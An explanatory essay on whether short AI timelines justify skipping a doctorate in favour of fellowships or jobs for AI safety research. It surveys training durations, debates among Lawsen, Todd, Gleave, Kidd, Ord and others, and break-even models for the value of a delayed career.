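# Short AI timelines as a reason to bypass slow academic training

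## The argument and the training routes it compares

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of the technical work is machine-learning research, and the traditional way into that is a doctorate, sometimes followed by a postdoctoral post and, for a minority, a tenure-track job at a university. Many of the field's funders and organisers have argued that this route takes too long because very powerful AI may be only a few years away. They think newcomers should instead enter through short fellowships (paid, mentored research placements that last months and lead to no degree) or take jobs with employers who don't require a doctorate.

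Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within N years.
2. Academic training takes about N years.
3. Safety work that a person finishes after that arrival is worth little.
4. Faster routes train people well enough to do useful work.
5. So people should take the faster routes.

Each of these steps is worth taking seriously, but the first two are vaguer than they look, and much of the disagreement is about the fourth.

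Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. A person's AI timelines are the probabilities they assign to different arrival dates for AI of a stated level. Timelines are short when much of that probability falls within about ten years. People usually quote their median forecast, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that such AI will have arrived. It is not a prediction that the AI will arrive on that date.

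Gleave, Ortega and McGowan recommend a doctorate to many newcomers, but they accept part of the timing argument. Their essay mainly gives the views of the safety researcher Adam Gleave. They want more people to become research leads, who generate and filter research ideas and decide how to respond to results, while research contributors carry out someone else's plan. Becoming a research lead takes around five years, they write, so it looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years. It looks much better to someone who expects it in ten years, because that leaves about five years to use the training.

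A reader replied that this works only if AI is *about* ten years off. Someone who merely thinks AI will probably come within ten years has to allow for year one as well as year nine. But a person with a ten-year median also gives a 50% chance to AI taking longer, perhaps much longer. N isn't a deadline, so subtracting the length of a doctorate from it doesn't show how much someone would give up by doing one.

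### How long each route takes

The American figures come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal agency that surveys everyone who earns a research doctorate in the United States. In 2024, 91.5% of them responded. That year's computing graduates had taken a median of 5.7 years from the start of their doctoral programme, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. The median was 7.0 years from the start of any graduate study and 8.3 years from the bachelor's degree, but those spans can include separate master's degrees and years in a job. The 5.7-year figure is therefore the most useful one for a student deciding whether to enter a programme, although it covers only people who finished.

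British doctorates are shorter. UKRI, the UK's main public funder of research, says it usually funds full-time students for three to four years, and UKRI (2023) set four years for every student at doctoral training centres in AI. Funding can run out before a thesis is done, but under UKRI's *Studentship information for students*, projects in at least one UKRI research council should be small enough for the student to submit within the funded period.

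The length of a doctorate varies more across Europe as a whole. The European University Association surveyed 217 universities for *Where does European doctoral education stand 20 years after the Salzburg Principles?* (2025). Asked about their average full-time doctorate, 40% said it took three to four years, 28% said four and a half, and 26% said five or more. In the 2017–18 survey, 51% had said three to four years, so European doctorates have been getting slightly longer. These figures cover all subjects, and computing may differ.

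A postdoctoral post adds about two years for those who take one. In *How well did prior postdoctoral appointments prepare PhDs for their careers?*, Zhou (2022) reported an average of 27.0 months among 213 former postdocs in engineering, mathematics and computer science. Next is the tenure track, a probationary period after which an American university decides whether to give a professor a permanent post. It averages 5.7 years in a survey by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP, 2022). The profession's 1940 Statement on tenure sets a maximum of seven years, but some universities allow more. The MIT School of Science normally allows eight, according to its *Information on the School of Science's standards and processes for faculty promotions*.

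A short fellowship takes a small fraction of the time that academic training does. MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) began as a pilot in the winter of 2021–22. Its core phase has run for roughly ten to twelve weeks, and some fellows stay on for an extension of several months.

The table gives rough end dates for someone who starts in autumn 2027, the next usual intake for doctorates. The last two rows are only approximate because they add medians to averages.

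| Route | Usual length | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Short fellowship, without extension | About three months | Around the end of 2027 |
| UK doctorate in an AI training centre | 4 years | Autumn 2031 |
| US computing doctorate | 5.7 years | Mid-2033 |
| US doctorate and postdoc | About 8 years | Autumn 2035 |
| US doctorate, postdoc and tenure decision | Nearly 14 years | 2041 |

Few computing graduates take the path in the bottom row, where the argument looks overwhelming. Among 2024 graduates who reported their plans, 19.6% had a definite postdoc and 56.5% a definite job, and 63% of the jobs were in industry, according to NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*. Multiplying the same figures gives about one graduate in ten going directly into a tenure-track post. Postdocs are becoming more common; their share of computing graduates'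 commitments rose by six to eight percentage points in a single year, according to NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. Still, the relevant comparison for most people is between a fellowship and a doctorate of four to six years.

It's also odd to count the tenure track as training. An assistant professor does research and supervises students from the first year, but doesn't have job security until the tenure decision. The same goes for postdocs, who are full-time researchers.

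### What a student does in those years

Much of a doctorate is research too. One four-year British programme, AI Decisions CDT's *Develop the skills to lead in AI innovation*, has a year of taught units followed by three years on a supervised research project. American students typically take courses alongside research for the first year or two, pass a qualifying examination, propose a thesis topic and spend the remaining years on research.

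Gleave and colleagues write that in many well-run laboratories, new students begin as something like apprentices. They work closely with a postdoc or an older student, often on that person's idea, and learn to implement a method, run experiments and write up the result. After a year or two they should switch to their own ideas, and later try to join those ideas into an agenda. A good mentor helps students make this transition faster. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced researcher can often tell at once whether it is promising, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets feedback every week.

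The second premise is much weaker for some students than for others. A student who works on AI safety from the start may produce useful papers in the second year, in which case the delay is closer to one year than five. Several commenters on the essay made this point. One of them, who holds a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, added that a student whose thesis is on another subject spends most of five years on work of only tangential relevance, and estimated that developing and evaluating research programmes takes up less than 1% of a student's time. Gleave and colleagues concede that a doctorate does very little to teach a student whether a result matters for safety, and that academic incentives are mostly unrelated to real-world impact. A student's topic and supervisor probably affect the true delay more than the official length of the degree does.

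The fourth premise, that faster routes train people well enough, depends on the job. It seems right for engineers and research contributors, and Gleave and colleagues agree. They advise people who want to be strong contributors to join a great team as a research engineer, where they will learn to execute faster than in a doctorate. For research leads, they think the premise is usually false. Industrial laboratories often set their agendas from the top, so junior employees get little practice at choosing problems, and most research leads there seem to have doctorates. But *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a German doctorate in AI safety, points out that the heads of Google's and Anthropic's interpretability teams, which study what goes on inside AI models, have no graduate degrees. Both observations are about people who succeeded, so they don't show a newcomer's odds.

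The five-step version of the argument also doesn't address how much people still have to learn after a short fellowship. Gleave and colleagues estimate that it takes five years to acquire a research lead's skills. If they are right that judgement comes from years of trying ideas under a good mentor, then someone who does a three-month fellowship instead starts useful work sooner but still has most of the learning ahead of them, in a job that may not provide it. One commenter made a similar point about MATS, whose mentors often meet their fellows weekly but only for a limited time. Another suspected that many mentors would happily continue afterwards, and a third thought that five years as a research engineer teaches research skills at least as well as most doctorates do. So the dispute is partly about where people learn best, and agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive wouldn't settle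 that.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with timelines

People also avoid doctorates for reasons that would be just as good if transformative AI were fifty years away:

- The pay is low: the minimum stipend for a British doctoral student is £21,805 for 2026–27, according to UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders*.
- Doctoral students tend to be unhappy, and the work can damage their mental health.
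- Supervision is often poor, because many supervisors have little time, weak incentives to teach, or no expertise in the student's topic.
- Universities lack the computing power for some experiments, and academics often can't look inside the most advanced commercial models.
- Most academic papers never influence the companies that build AI, and people outside those companies don't hear which problems are urgent.
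- Some laboratories teach bad habits, such as obscure writing or putting publication ahead of honest results.

It's hard to tell how far timelines have driven people out of universities, because they usually come together with the other reasons on this list. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* groups its reasons against under six headings. The last, the long commitment of three to seven years depending on the country, gets three sentences, one of which mentions short timelines.

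Pay alone can draw large numbers of people away from graduate school. *Reversing the Computing Research Workforce Shortfall* (Hambrusch, Pollock and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 2010 and 2023 the yearly number of domestic students earning computing bachelor's degrees in the United States rose by more than 65,000, while the number earning doctorates rose by 433. According to the paper, technology companies recruit students into lucrative internships in the third year of college, and many accept full-time jobs before they have considered graduate school. This explanation doesn't involve AI timelines, so a talented graduate's choice of a company over a university is weak evidence about when the graduate expects transformative AI.

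### Three different conclusions

The last step, "people should take the faster routes", is also ambiguous. It can be advice to an individual to skip a doctorate, a rule for a funder not to pay for doctorates, or a strategy of building the field outside universities. People often treat these as the same claim, but each needs its own support.

For an individual, the choice between a job and a doctorate depends a lot on who would otherwise fill the position. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, despite its title, uses this point in favour of doctorates. A safety organisation that turns down one applicant will hire another who also cares about safety, whereas a university place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in the subject. Taking the university place may therefore add a safety researcher rather than only replace one, as taking the job may do. The essay also notes that jobs in the field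 are competitive, and that a doctorate may be the best option for someone who has tried and failed to get one.

A funder faces a different choice from a student, because other people already pay for doctorates. In the United States, 84.9% of the 2024 computing graduates had received tuition remission, according to NCSES, and in Europe universities and national funding agencies carry much of the cost. One reply to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* called the doctorate the easiest source of research funding for someone who doesn't yet have one. A funder could agree and still spend its money on fellowships, on the grounds that governments won't pay for them. Its refusal to fund a doctorate then wouldn't be evidence about whether the student should do one.

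The claim about the field is the most ambitious of the three. Even if most newcomers should hurry, the field might benefit from having some people train slowly in case AI takes longer than expected, and it needs professors to supervise doctorates in safety. Commenters on Gleave and colleagues' essay disagreed about whether universities are replaceable. One argued that academia is the only system that will produce good researchers at scale over the next few years, and that MATS is impressive but tiny. Another offered to bet that industrial laboratories will train many more alignment researchers than universities do. The defender of academia also worried that the academics willing to supervise safety students keep leaving for industry.

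## What a five-year delay costs one researcher

Leaving aside what the field needs, someone choosing between a doctorate and a job can ask how much of their career a long wait would use up if very powerful AI might arrive in any year. Alex Lawsen worked out an answer in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). He was then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, but he wrote the post quickly and spoke only for himself.

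### Lawsen's calculation

Lawsen started from a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, which combined the predictions of users on the website Metaculus. AGI usually means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The users' median date was July 2027, but they gave only a 7% chance to AGI arriving in 2027. They gave a 25% chance to it arriving before August 2024 and an 11% chance to it not arriving before 2050. The calculation uses two other figures from the forecast: a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, then about six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived.

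The calculation leaves out the 9% chance that AGI is already here, because in that case it's too late for the choice to matter. Of the remaining 91 percentage points, 41 are for cases where AGI hasn't arrived by the end of the six-year delay. Lawsen then assumed that all work after AGI arrives is useless, which he thought very unlikely. On that assumption, a six-year delay leaves a career with 41/91, or 45%, of its value. Waiting is worthwhile if it makes the person's later work more than 91/41, or about 2.2, times as valuable.

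The 45% figure is the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived when the student finishes. It equals the share of expected useful working years that come after the doctorate only if the risk of AGI arriving is the same every year, and in this forecast the risk falls over time. Joining the forecast's dates with a smooth curve and ignoring everything after 2050 puts a little under 60% of the expected useful years after January 2029. The doctorate would then have to multiply later output by about 1.7 to break even.

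Lawsen warned readers not to take the Metaculus figures at face value, because nobody can forecast this kind of thing reliably. He thought the extra uncertainty should flatten the distribution, which makes planning around one date even less sensible. He acknowledged that it may also put more weight on very early dates, and that counts against waiting.

He also thought it was badly wrong to treat a doctorate as six lost years. He compared it to an entry-level research job, and mentioned the work Alex Turner and Collin Burns did as students. Someone who skips the doctorate gets a different career, not the same one six years sooner, and that career also tends to begin with a couple of years of learning the basics. Some jobs require or nearly require a doctorate, so there is no faster route to them to compare.

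Some of his other points favour the faster routes. If AGI comes soon, it will probably be because developers scaled up something like today's best models, which are harder to work on in academia than in industry. A doctoral student also may not get to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many careers don't need a doctorate, so he thought it was a mistake to start one before checking whether you could enter those careers directly. But he expected personal fit to matter much more than these points, because doctorates vary so much and suit some people so badly.

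### What the replies add

Tristan Cook, who commented on Lawsen's post the same day, agreed with its points about medians and personal fit but didn't think they proved the claim in its title. Cook argued that forecasts had been shortening for several years, so the ideal number of people doing doctorates had probably fallen, and he suggested treating this as a higher bar for personal fit. Lawsen replied that his conclusion followed from two claims, that timelines don't change the value of the options very much and that fit changes it a lot. Cook rejected the first claim. Lawsen also doubted that anyone should decide centrally what fraction of a community does what, though he admitted he hadn't argued for this.

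Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, raised a more detailed objection. The 45% calculation treats every year of work before AGI as equally valuable, but Todd thought early years were worth much more. He estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and, if timelines were short, would probably still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. He argued that in such a field, a year of community building is worth 10–20% more if it happens a year earlier, and an extra year of labour now is worth three to ten times as much as one in a decade. Compounding 10–20% over ten years multiplies the value by only 2.6 to 6.2. A factor of ten requires average growth of about 26% a year, which is possible if growth slows gradually from 40%.

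Some steps in research also have to happen in order. In Todd's example, 100 people working for one year achieve far less than 10 people working for ten years. A researcher who starts late can't make up the lost time by working with more colleagues.

Todd's last argument was that people should act as if timelines are shorter than they believe, because the community can have more impact if AI comes soon. If short (under ten years), medium and long timelines are equally likely, Todd thought it might be best to put something like 70% of people's effort into preparing for short timelines and 15% into each of the others. This advice is about dividing a community's effort, which the philosopher Toby Ord and the research organisation Forethought have also written about. It's less clear how one person should apply it.

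Lawsen agreed that a fuller model should include these effects, but he thought he had also left out some that pointed the other way. People who work just before AGI arrives will have a much better picture of what it looks like. A field that grows mainly by adding junior people may also need more research leads to direct them, so a lead's work could become more valuable over time.

He also argued that a doctorate is closer to removing the most junior years of a career than to delaying every year equally. If doctoral training teaches as much as a job does, a new graduate can work at about the same level as someone who took the job instead. In that case, the researcher has lost a beginner's output, which is usually the least valuable of a career. Todd accepted that there are reasons for work to become more valuable as AGI gets closer.

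The two were partly talking about different kinds of work. Growth is a strong reason to hurry for someone who recruits or trains people, because those people can start sooner and recruit others in turn. It's a weaker reason for a researcher, whose results may depend on knowing what future AI systems will be like.

### A general break-even formula

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured them.

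Suppose the risk of arrival is the same every year. The half-life, H, is the number of years within which arrival has a 50% chance. Someone who starts direct work now, meaning work on the safety problem itself, produces one unit a year until transformative AI arrives, and nothing they do afterwards counts. If a doctorate takes d years, the share of those expected units that falls after the doctorate is:

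r = 2^(−d/H)

The rest, 1 − r, falls during the doctorate. Now suppose that research during the doctorate is worth a fraction p of direct work, and that the doctorate multiplies output in every later year by q. The doctoral route is worth p(1 − r) + qr, compared with 1 for the direct route. The two are equal when:

q = (1 − p(1 − r)) / r

For a five-year doctorate, the formula gives these break-even values of q:

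| Half-life | Share left after five years (r) | q if doctoral research is worth nothing (p = 0) | q if it is worth half (p = 0.5) | q if p = 0.5 and a year's work loses value at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 years | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 years | 31% | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The last column applies Todd's point that early work is worth more. The 15% is a continuous rate, so the formula uses r multiplied by e^(−0.15d). With a five-year half-life, this is equivalent to cutting the half-life to 2.4 years. If a year's work instead gains 5% in value each year, as it might for a research lead in a field full of newcomers, the middle case falls from 1.5 to 1.3. So the disagreement between Todd and Lawsen over whether work gains or loses value matters about as much as whether the half-life is three years or ten.

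The metaculus figures from 2023 correspond to a half-life of about 5.2 years, if the 45% comes from a constant risk.

Todd also said that moving a median from 25 years to 20 would make little difference, whereas the probability of AI within ten years could matter a lot. The formula supports this. With p = 0, shortening the half-life from 25 years to 20 raises q from 1.15 to 1.19, while shortening it from five years to three raises q from 2.0 to 3.2. Lawsen's title is therefore about right for people who think AI is decades away, but much less so for those who think it's imminent, which is roughly what Cook suspected.

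The value of p matters about as much as the timeline. With a half-life of five years and a doctorate of five years, the formula reduces to q = 2 − p. A student whose thesis is on AI safety and who gets 80% as much done as they would have in a job needs to be only 20% more productive afterwards, while a student with an unrelated thesis needs to be twice as productive. The difference between a four-year British doctorate and a 5.7-year American one matters less. With p = 0.5, q is 1.4 for the first and 1.6 for the second.

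It's easy to overestimate q, which compares a graduate with the same person after five years in a job, not with the person who started the doctorate. Most people get a lot better at research during a doctorate, but most also get a lot better at their work during five years of employment. Someone could correctly think a doctorate made them three times as good and still have a q of about 1.

### "Within ten years" and "in ten years"

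Tamsin Leake, a reader, objected when Gleave and colleagues subtracted five years of training from ten. Leake concluded that, depending on the distribution, people who expect AI within ten years should start research as soon as possible.

Leake is right that the phrases mean different things, but the conclusion depends heavily on which distribution someone has. Take a five-year doctorate that produces no useful research:

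- If AI will arrive in exactly ten years, half the useful time is left after the doctorate, so q has to be 2.
- If AI has a half-life of ten years, 71% of the expected useful time is left, so q has to be only 1.4.
- If AI will certainly arrive within ten years and every date is equally likely, 25% is left, so q has to be 4.

Leake's example of "within ten years" was a half-life of ten years. On that assumption, the doctorate looks better than in the subtraction Leake was criticising. There is a 29% chance that AI arrives before the student finishes, but also a 25% chance that it takes more than twenty years, which would leave the researcher many useful years. Confidence that AI won't take long would weaken the case for a doctorate, but a ten-year median doesn't imply that confidence.

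Another commenter on the essay argued, without the arithmetic, that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible world. If a doctorate makes someone's research three times better, they could do it for half as long and still accomplish more. The commenter found a factor of three plausible because research is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few results matter far more than the rest. The commenter also opposed doctorates that don't contribute directly to alignment, at least for people whose aim is to prevent extinction, but didn't think Leake's argument justified that position.

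### Whether a doctorate makes people that much better

No one in this debate has measured q, and much of the disagreement about doctorates is about how large it is. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), Gleave and colleagues think q is large for future research leads, who have to learn from many failed ideas. Programming quickly helps only by giving them more examples to learn from.

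A university department has several people who can help a student develop research judgement faster. The essay recommends that students learn to predict the judgement of as many good researchers as they can, including other professors, postdocs and senior students. At some point the student's judgement will start to differ from the supervisor's, which the essay treats as a sign of progress. The funding lasts three to five years, long enough to try two or more ambitious agendas that might fail. Supervisors have some reason to help, because others judge them partly by how well their students do. The pressure to publish teaches students to write for other machine-learning researchers, which helps if they want those researchers to take safety seriously.

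The essay criticizes the alternatives more strongly than it praises universities. Independent researchers usually work alone and without a mentor, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Mentoring matters less in fields where experiments give quick answers. Safety non-profits often have a fixed agenda and fairly junior staff, who may not be good mentors. One independent researcher who commented on Lawsen's post had avoided a doctorate largely because of the pay. They reported needing much more initiative to develop the skills that doctoral students typically pick up, and worried about having less credibility, but still thought these drawbacks were worth it to be able to learn only the skills that help with alignment.

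Gleave and colleagues support their case by saying that doctorates have a better track record than most alternatives. That isn't strong evidence about q, since good departments choose people who were likely to become good researchers anyway. When a commenter complained that many laboratories teach bad methods, Gleave replied that a doctorate still drills certain habits into students, such as including a baseline, repeating runs with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He often found these missing from safety research by people without a doctorate or close mentoring. He had also seen plenty of students with flawed supervisors turn out fine, but he allowed that the admissions process might explain much of their success.

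The essay makes another concession that affects the size of q. If today's approaches to safety are more or less enough, the most valuable work may be to implement and scale them, and the field wouldn't need many new agendas. A doctorate would then make people better at something of limited use. This seems more likely if AI is close, because a new agenda would have less time to produce anything.

In *What's the causal effect of a PhD?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022) wrote that since starting a PhD he had come to see it as much less useful than he'd expected, and that he usually advised people against doing one. He still thought it had taught him to understand a topic deeply, which made it easier to get into new topics later, and that many students learn to work on their own.

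*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by Jan Wehner, is less positive about the feedback students get. Projects run for months or years, and students find out long after finishing whether anyone will publish or use the result. They may see their supervisor only once a week, whereas people in a company or non-profit typically have more frequent contact with a manager and a team to learn from. But the essay adds that having a great mentor matters more than any of this. It also lists research taste, the ability to come up with and judge ideas, among the good reasons to do a doctorate, because students are free to have ideas and watch them fail.

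The two essays mostly agree about what makes a good researcher but disagree about how often a doctorate provides it. Someone with a particular offer can fairly easily ask the supervisor's current students whether their doctorates do, and the answer should probably change their estimate of q more than anything they could read about the average doctorate.

Wehner called access to computing power a medium-sized problem for academics. They can often show that an idea works on a small model, but then someone with a bigger budget has to like it enough to try it at scale. He regularly gave up on experiments because he didn't think he had the computing power. The problem is smaller for theory, for building benchmarks, and for interpretability work that only needs small models.

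Gleave and colleagues write that the best option on one track is usually much better than the median option on another. For example, an engineering job at a top safety non-profit probably beats a doctorate in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. If so, Lawsen was right to put personal fit first for anyone with a half-life of ten years or more, since the break-even factors there are only 1.2 to 1.4 before any loss of value over time. With a half-life of three years and an unrelated thesis, the break-even factor is 3.2, and few doctorates are likely to beat five years in a good job by that much.

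### Leaving early

All these calculations assume that a student who starts a doctorate finishes it. Bilal Chughtai (2024) pointed out in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* that they don't have to. They can leave if the doctorate goes badly, a better job comes up, or AI starts to look close.

A student who starts a doctorate and leaves early therefore loses much less than one who finishes. With a half-life of five years and p = 0.5, a student who leaves after one year having gained nothing has lost about 6% of the expected value of their career. The loss is 12% after two years and 25% after all five. These figures are probably slightly too low for an American doctorate, where coursework makes p lowest at the beginning.

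Lawsen observed that it's easier to drop out of a doctorate than to drop into one. Many programmes have December deadlines for the following September, so someone who decides in January that they want a doctorate can lose a year and a half. Pay is another obstacle. Gleave and colleagues say that starting a doctorate feels like getting richer after an undergraduate degree, but means a massive pay cut after an industry job.

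Chughtai therefore recommended that even people who weren't sure they wanted a doctorate apply, particularly those who had just finished a fellowship such as MATS and had no firm plans. He guessed that applications would take a few days to a few weeks of full-time work, plus fees of around $80 each. An offer gives the applicant most of a year to see what other opportunities come up. One reader who had vaguely assumed that doctorates took far too long decided to apply after reading the post and its replies.

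How much the option to leave is worth depends on whether students get a warning. In the constant-risk model they don't. The expected wait for AI stays the same until the day it arrives, so students never learn anything about timelines that would be a reason to leave. Lawsen raised a version of this problem in his exchange with Todd. If a student's timelines shorten because AGI has arrived, it's too late to switch, but a student who learns that AGI is further off than expected still has time to switch. He took that as a reason to act as if timelines are short, although he was unsure whether the possibility of changing one's mind favors this overall.

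Students do get plenty of warning about their own situation. Before starting his doctorate, Wehner committed to reassessing it later and being ready to leave. By then he was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed that his work had an impact, so he left. He had still published research on the safety and interpretability of language models as a student, according to IAPS, the policy institute where he now works, so the years weren't wasted. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* says that many more students should quit, and that they don't partly because quitting feels like failing and letting people down. Being able to quit doesn't help a student much if leaving would be too painful. Chughtai adds that dropping out may upset the supervisor and have bad knock-on effects for the safety community.

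### Kidd's rule for choosing a plan

In practice people have several possible plans and don't know when AI will arrive. Ryan Kidd (2023), in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, proposed a way to choose. Kidd, a co-director of MATS, had seen many newcomers adopt short timelines and immediately drop everything for projects that might pay off if AI came soon. Many of them, he thought, lacked the skills or experience to make much difference in that case. He sometimes gives people an exercise instead of telling them what to do:

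1. Write down how likely you think it is that AGI arrives in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. Write down what you would do if you were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each of those plans would reduce the risk of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest score.

In mathematics, "argmax" is the option that gives the highest value. The rule is against planning only for the date that someone thinks is most likely. A person who could do very little by 2027 but a great deal by 2042 may be right to spend years training, even if they think 2027 is more likely.

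However, the rule can pick the wrong plan if people score each plan only in the scenario they wrote it for. In this invented example, plan A is to start direct work now and plan B is to do a doctorate first:

| | 2027 | 2032 | 2042 | Score in its own scenario | Score across all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | | |
| Impact of plan A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
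| Impact of plan B | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Plan A is meant for AGI arriving in 2027, and plan B for AGI arriving in 2042. Plan A has the higher expected value, 0.75 to 0.53, when we add up impact times probability over 2027, 2032 and 2042. Counting each plan only at its own date would put B ahead, 0.45 to 0.30, but this leaves out the 2032 case, in which A would also do a lot of good and B would do little.

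Kidd partly allows for this. The "~" in his title means "approximately", and he suggests that people who are risk averse about their impact should consider blending their plans so that they achieve something whenever AGI arrives. In the example, though, plan A is better even for someone who doesn't mind risk. The ranking also depends on what the student gets done along the way. If the student were already producing good safety research by 2032, giving plan B an impact of 0.8 that year, B would score slightly higher than A, at 0.77 to 0.75.

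Kidd's advice seems to conflict with Todd's claim that short timelines deserve extra weight. Both may be right, because Todd was talking about what the community could achieve if AI came soon, and Kidd about what an inexperienced person could. But several of Kidd's readers thought he was too pessimistic about beginners. One had seen a few people make useful contributions in their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning. Another often heard people justify a doctorate by saying they would have no impact if timelines were short, and thought these people were forgetting about work outside research, such as governance and outreach.

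The choice of dates also affects the answer. A reader who put most of the probability within five years asked why the exercise didn't use 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd replied that his dates were a reasonable default, given what people in the community believed, and that others could choose their own. Anyone doing the exercise in December 2026 would need to choose new dates, because 2027 would be only weeks away.

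Another reader used a different rule, taken from optimal stopping theory. It says to explore for the first 1/e of the available time, about 37%, and then commit. With fifteen years to go, that allows five or six years of exploring. But the reader wasn't sure when the exploring had begun. Counting earlier work as a software engineer left about three years, and also counting a computer science degree left less than one.

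Perhaps the most useful objection was that the exercise assumes people settle their plans in advance. A plan that treats the date of AGI as certain leaves out the value of learning more. Someone who tries research for six months learns whether they're good at it and can better estimate their impact. One of Kidd's readers suggested comparing policies instead, such as following one strategy until 2027 and changing it if AGI hasn't arrived. The same reader advised people who think they would be great researchers in ten years, but who have never done research, to try an internship or publish something before applying to graduate school.

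## How timelines should shape a whole field's choices

A student can follow only one plan at a time, but a field has enough people and money to send some newcomers into jobs this year and others into doctorates. The field has to choose how many to send each way, and the right split depends on which kinds of work gain most from an early start.

### Ord's five effects

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, took up this question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He wrote about threats to humanity's survival, with AI as his main example, and described five effects that make an hour of work worth more or less depending on when someone does it.

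Ord's first consideration was nearsightedness, meaning that people can't see distant problems clearly. Someone might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safe and then learn that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. This favours long training over immediate direct work, but only if the training is general. A student who writes a thesis on one narrow safety problem takes the same risk as an employee who works on it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a mathematical model of when an AI developer should pause to do safety research, and it has a similar trade-off. Knowledge gained earlier protects more of the development that follows, but it loses more of its value before the developer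 reaches any given later model.

Course setting means finding out that a field is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, which does more good the earlier it happens. This is a reason to do work now, but mostly strategy work, which few newcomers are ready to do.

Self-improvement is the clearest reason for long training. Ord's example is a university degree, which someone should get early in a career to have more years to use it. He limited this to lasting improvements that need little upkeep, which probably include good research habits but not detailed knowledge of this year's AI models.

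Growth covers work that produces more labour later, such as recruiting. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He expected growth to slow once a movement had reached the people easiest to interest, and he warned that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Growth doesn't clearly favour either training route, because fellowships train people sooner, but only people who have learned a lot can train the next group.

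The last effect, which Todd also raised, is serial depth. Some steps in research have to happen in order, so someone has to begin early. That favours starting research now, including research that takes as long as a doctorate. MATS has instead leaned towards work that many people can do in parallel. Ord was less certain of serial depth than of the other effects. The examples he knew from business lasted a couple of years at most.

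Putting these together, Ord recommended more strategy, training and movement building over the following decade, with more of the direct research left for later. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. He expected the best career advice to shift from movement building to gathering flexible resources and then to specialist technical work. Twelve of those years have passed, so someone who accepts the 2014 analysis should now give more weight to direct work than Ord did then, even if they still expect human-level AI in 2040.

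### Who else will be around to help

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Ord's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that the analysis had overlooked who will be able to prepare. Many people will have the chance to prepare for AI that arrives late, but only those already working on the problem can prepare for AI that arrives early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) assumes that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the work done on it, so an extra unit of work adds value in inverse proportion to the total. If preparation for late AI will eventually receive ten times as much work as preparation for early AI, an extra unit of work on late AI does a tenth as much good.

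He counted AI as arriving "soon" if it came within 20 years and "later" if it came in the following 50. To compare the value of work on the two, he multiplied three ratios and filled them in with the median guesses of researchers at the institute:

- Soon was 0.22 times as likely as later.
- Present work on the soon case was 1.5 times as well aimed.
- The later case would receive 10 times as much work in total.

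The product is 3.3, so work on the soon case came out about three times as valuable as work on the later case. His second model assumed that work done now attracts more work in future, and it made work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable. The guesses varied so much that multiplying the lowest guess for each ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153.

Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that the field might want separate efforts for the two cases. His inputs are now old. Few people who follow AI would still think advanced AI only 0.22 times as likely to arrive in the soon period, which ends in 2035, as in the fifty years after it. If the two periods were equally likely and nothing else had changed, work on the soon case would come out ahead in both models, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. But the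 field has also grown a lot since 2015, which should have changed the other ratios.

### Ord's case for slow projects

By 2026 Ord was worried that some of his colleagues had become overconfident about short timelines. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, he defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance on either side.

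He has two reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people still disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that those who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Second, many of these well-informed people have wide forecasts too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario and is known for short timelines, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he still gave a 10% chance to a date after 2050. These are good reasons not to plan for a single year, but they are weaker objections to a wide forecast that puts half its probability in the next five years.

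Ord used to think there wasn't time to write another book, because a book takes about five years from planning to real influence. But he puts only a 1 in 5 chance on transformative AI arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He lists completing a PhD among the projects that pay off slowly, along with founding a research field, foundational research and training promising students. Under the break-even formula for an individual, 80% means that a doctorate that produces nothing useful along the way has to make later work only 1.25 times as valuable.

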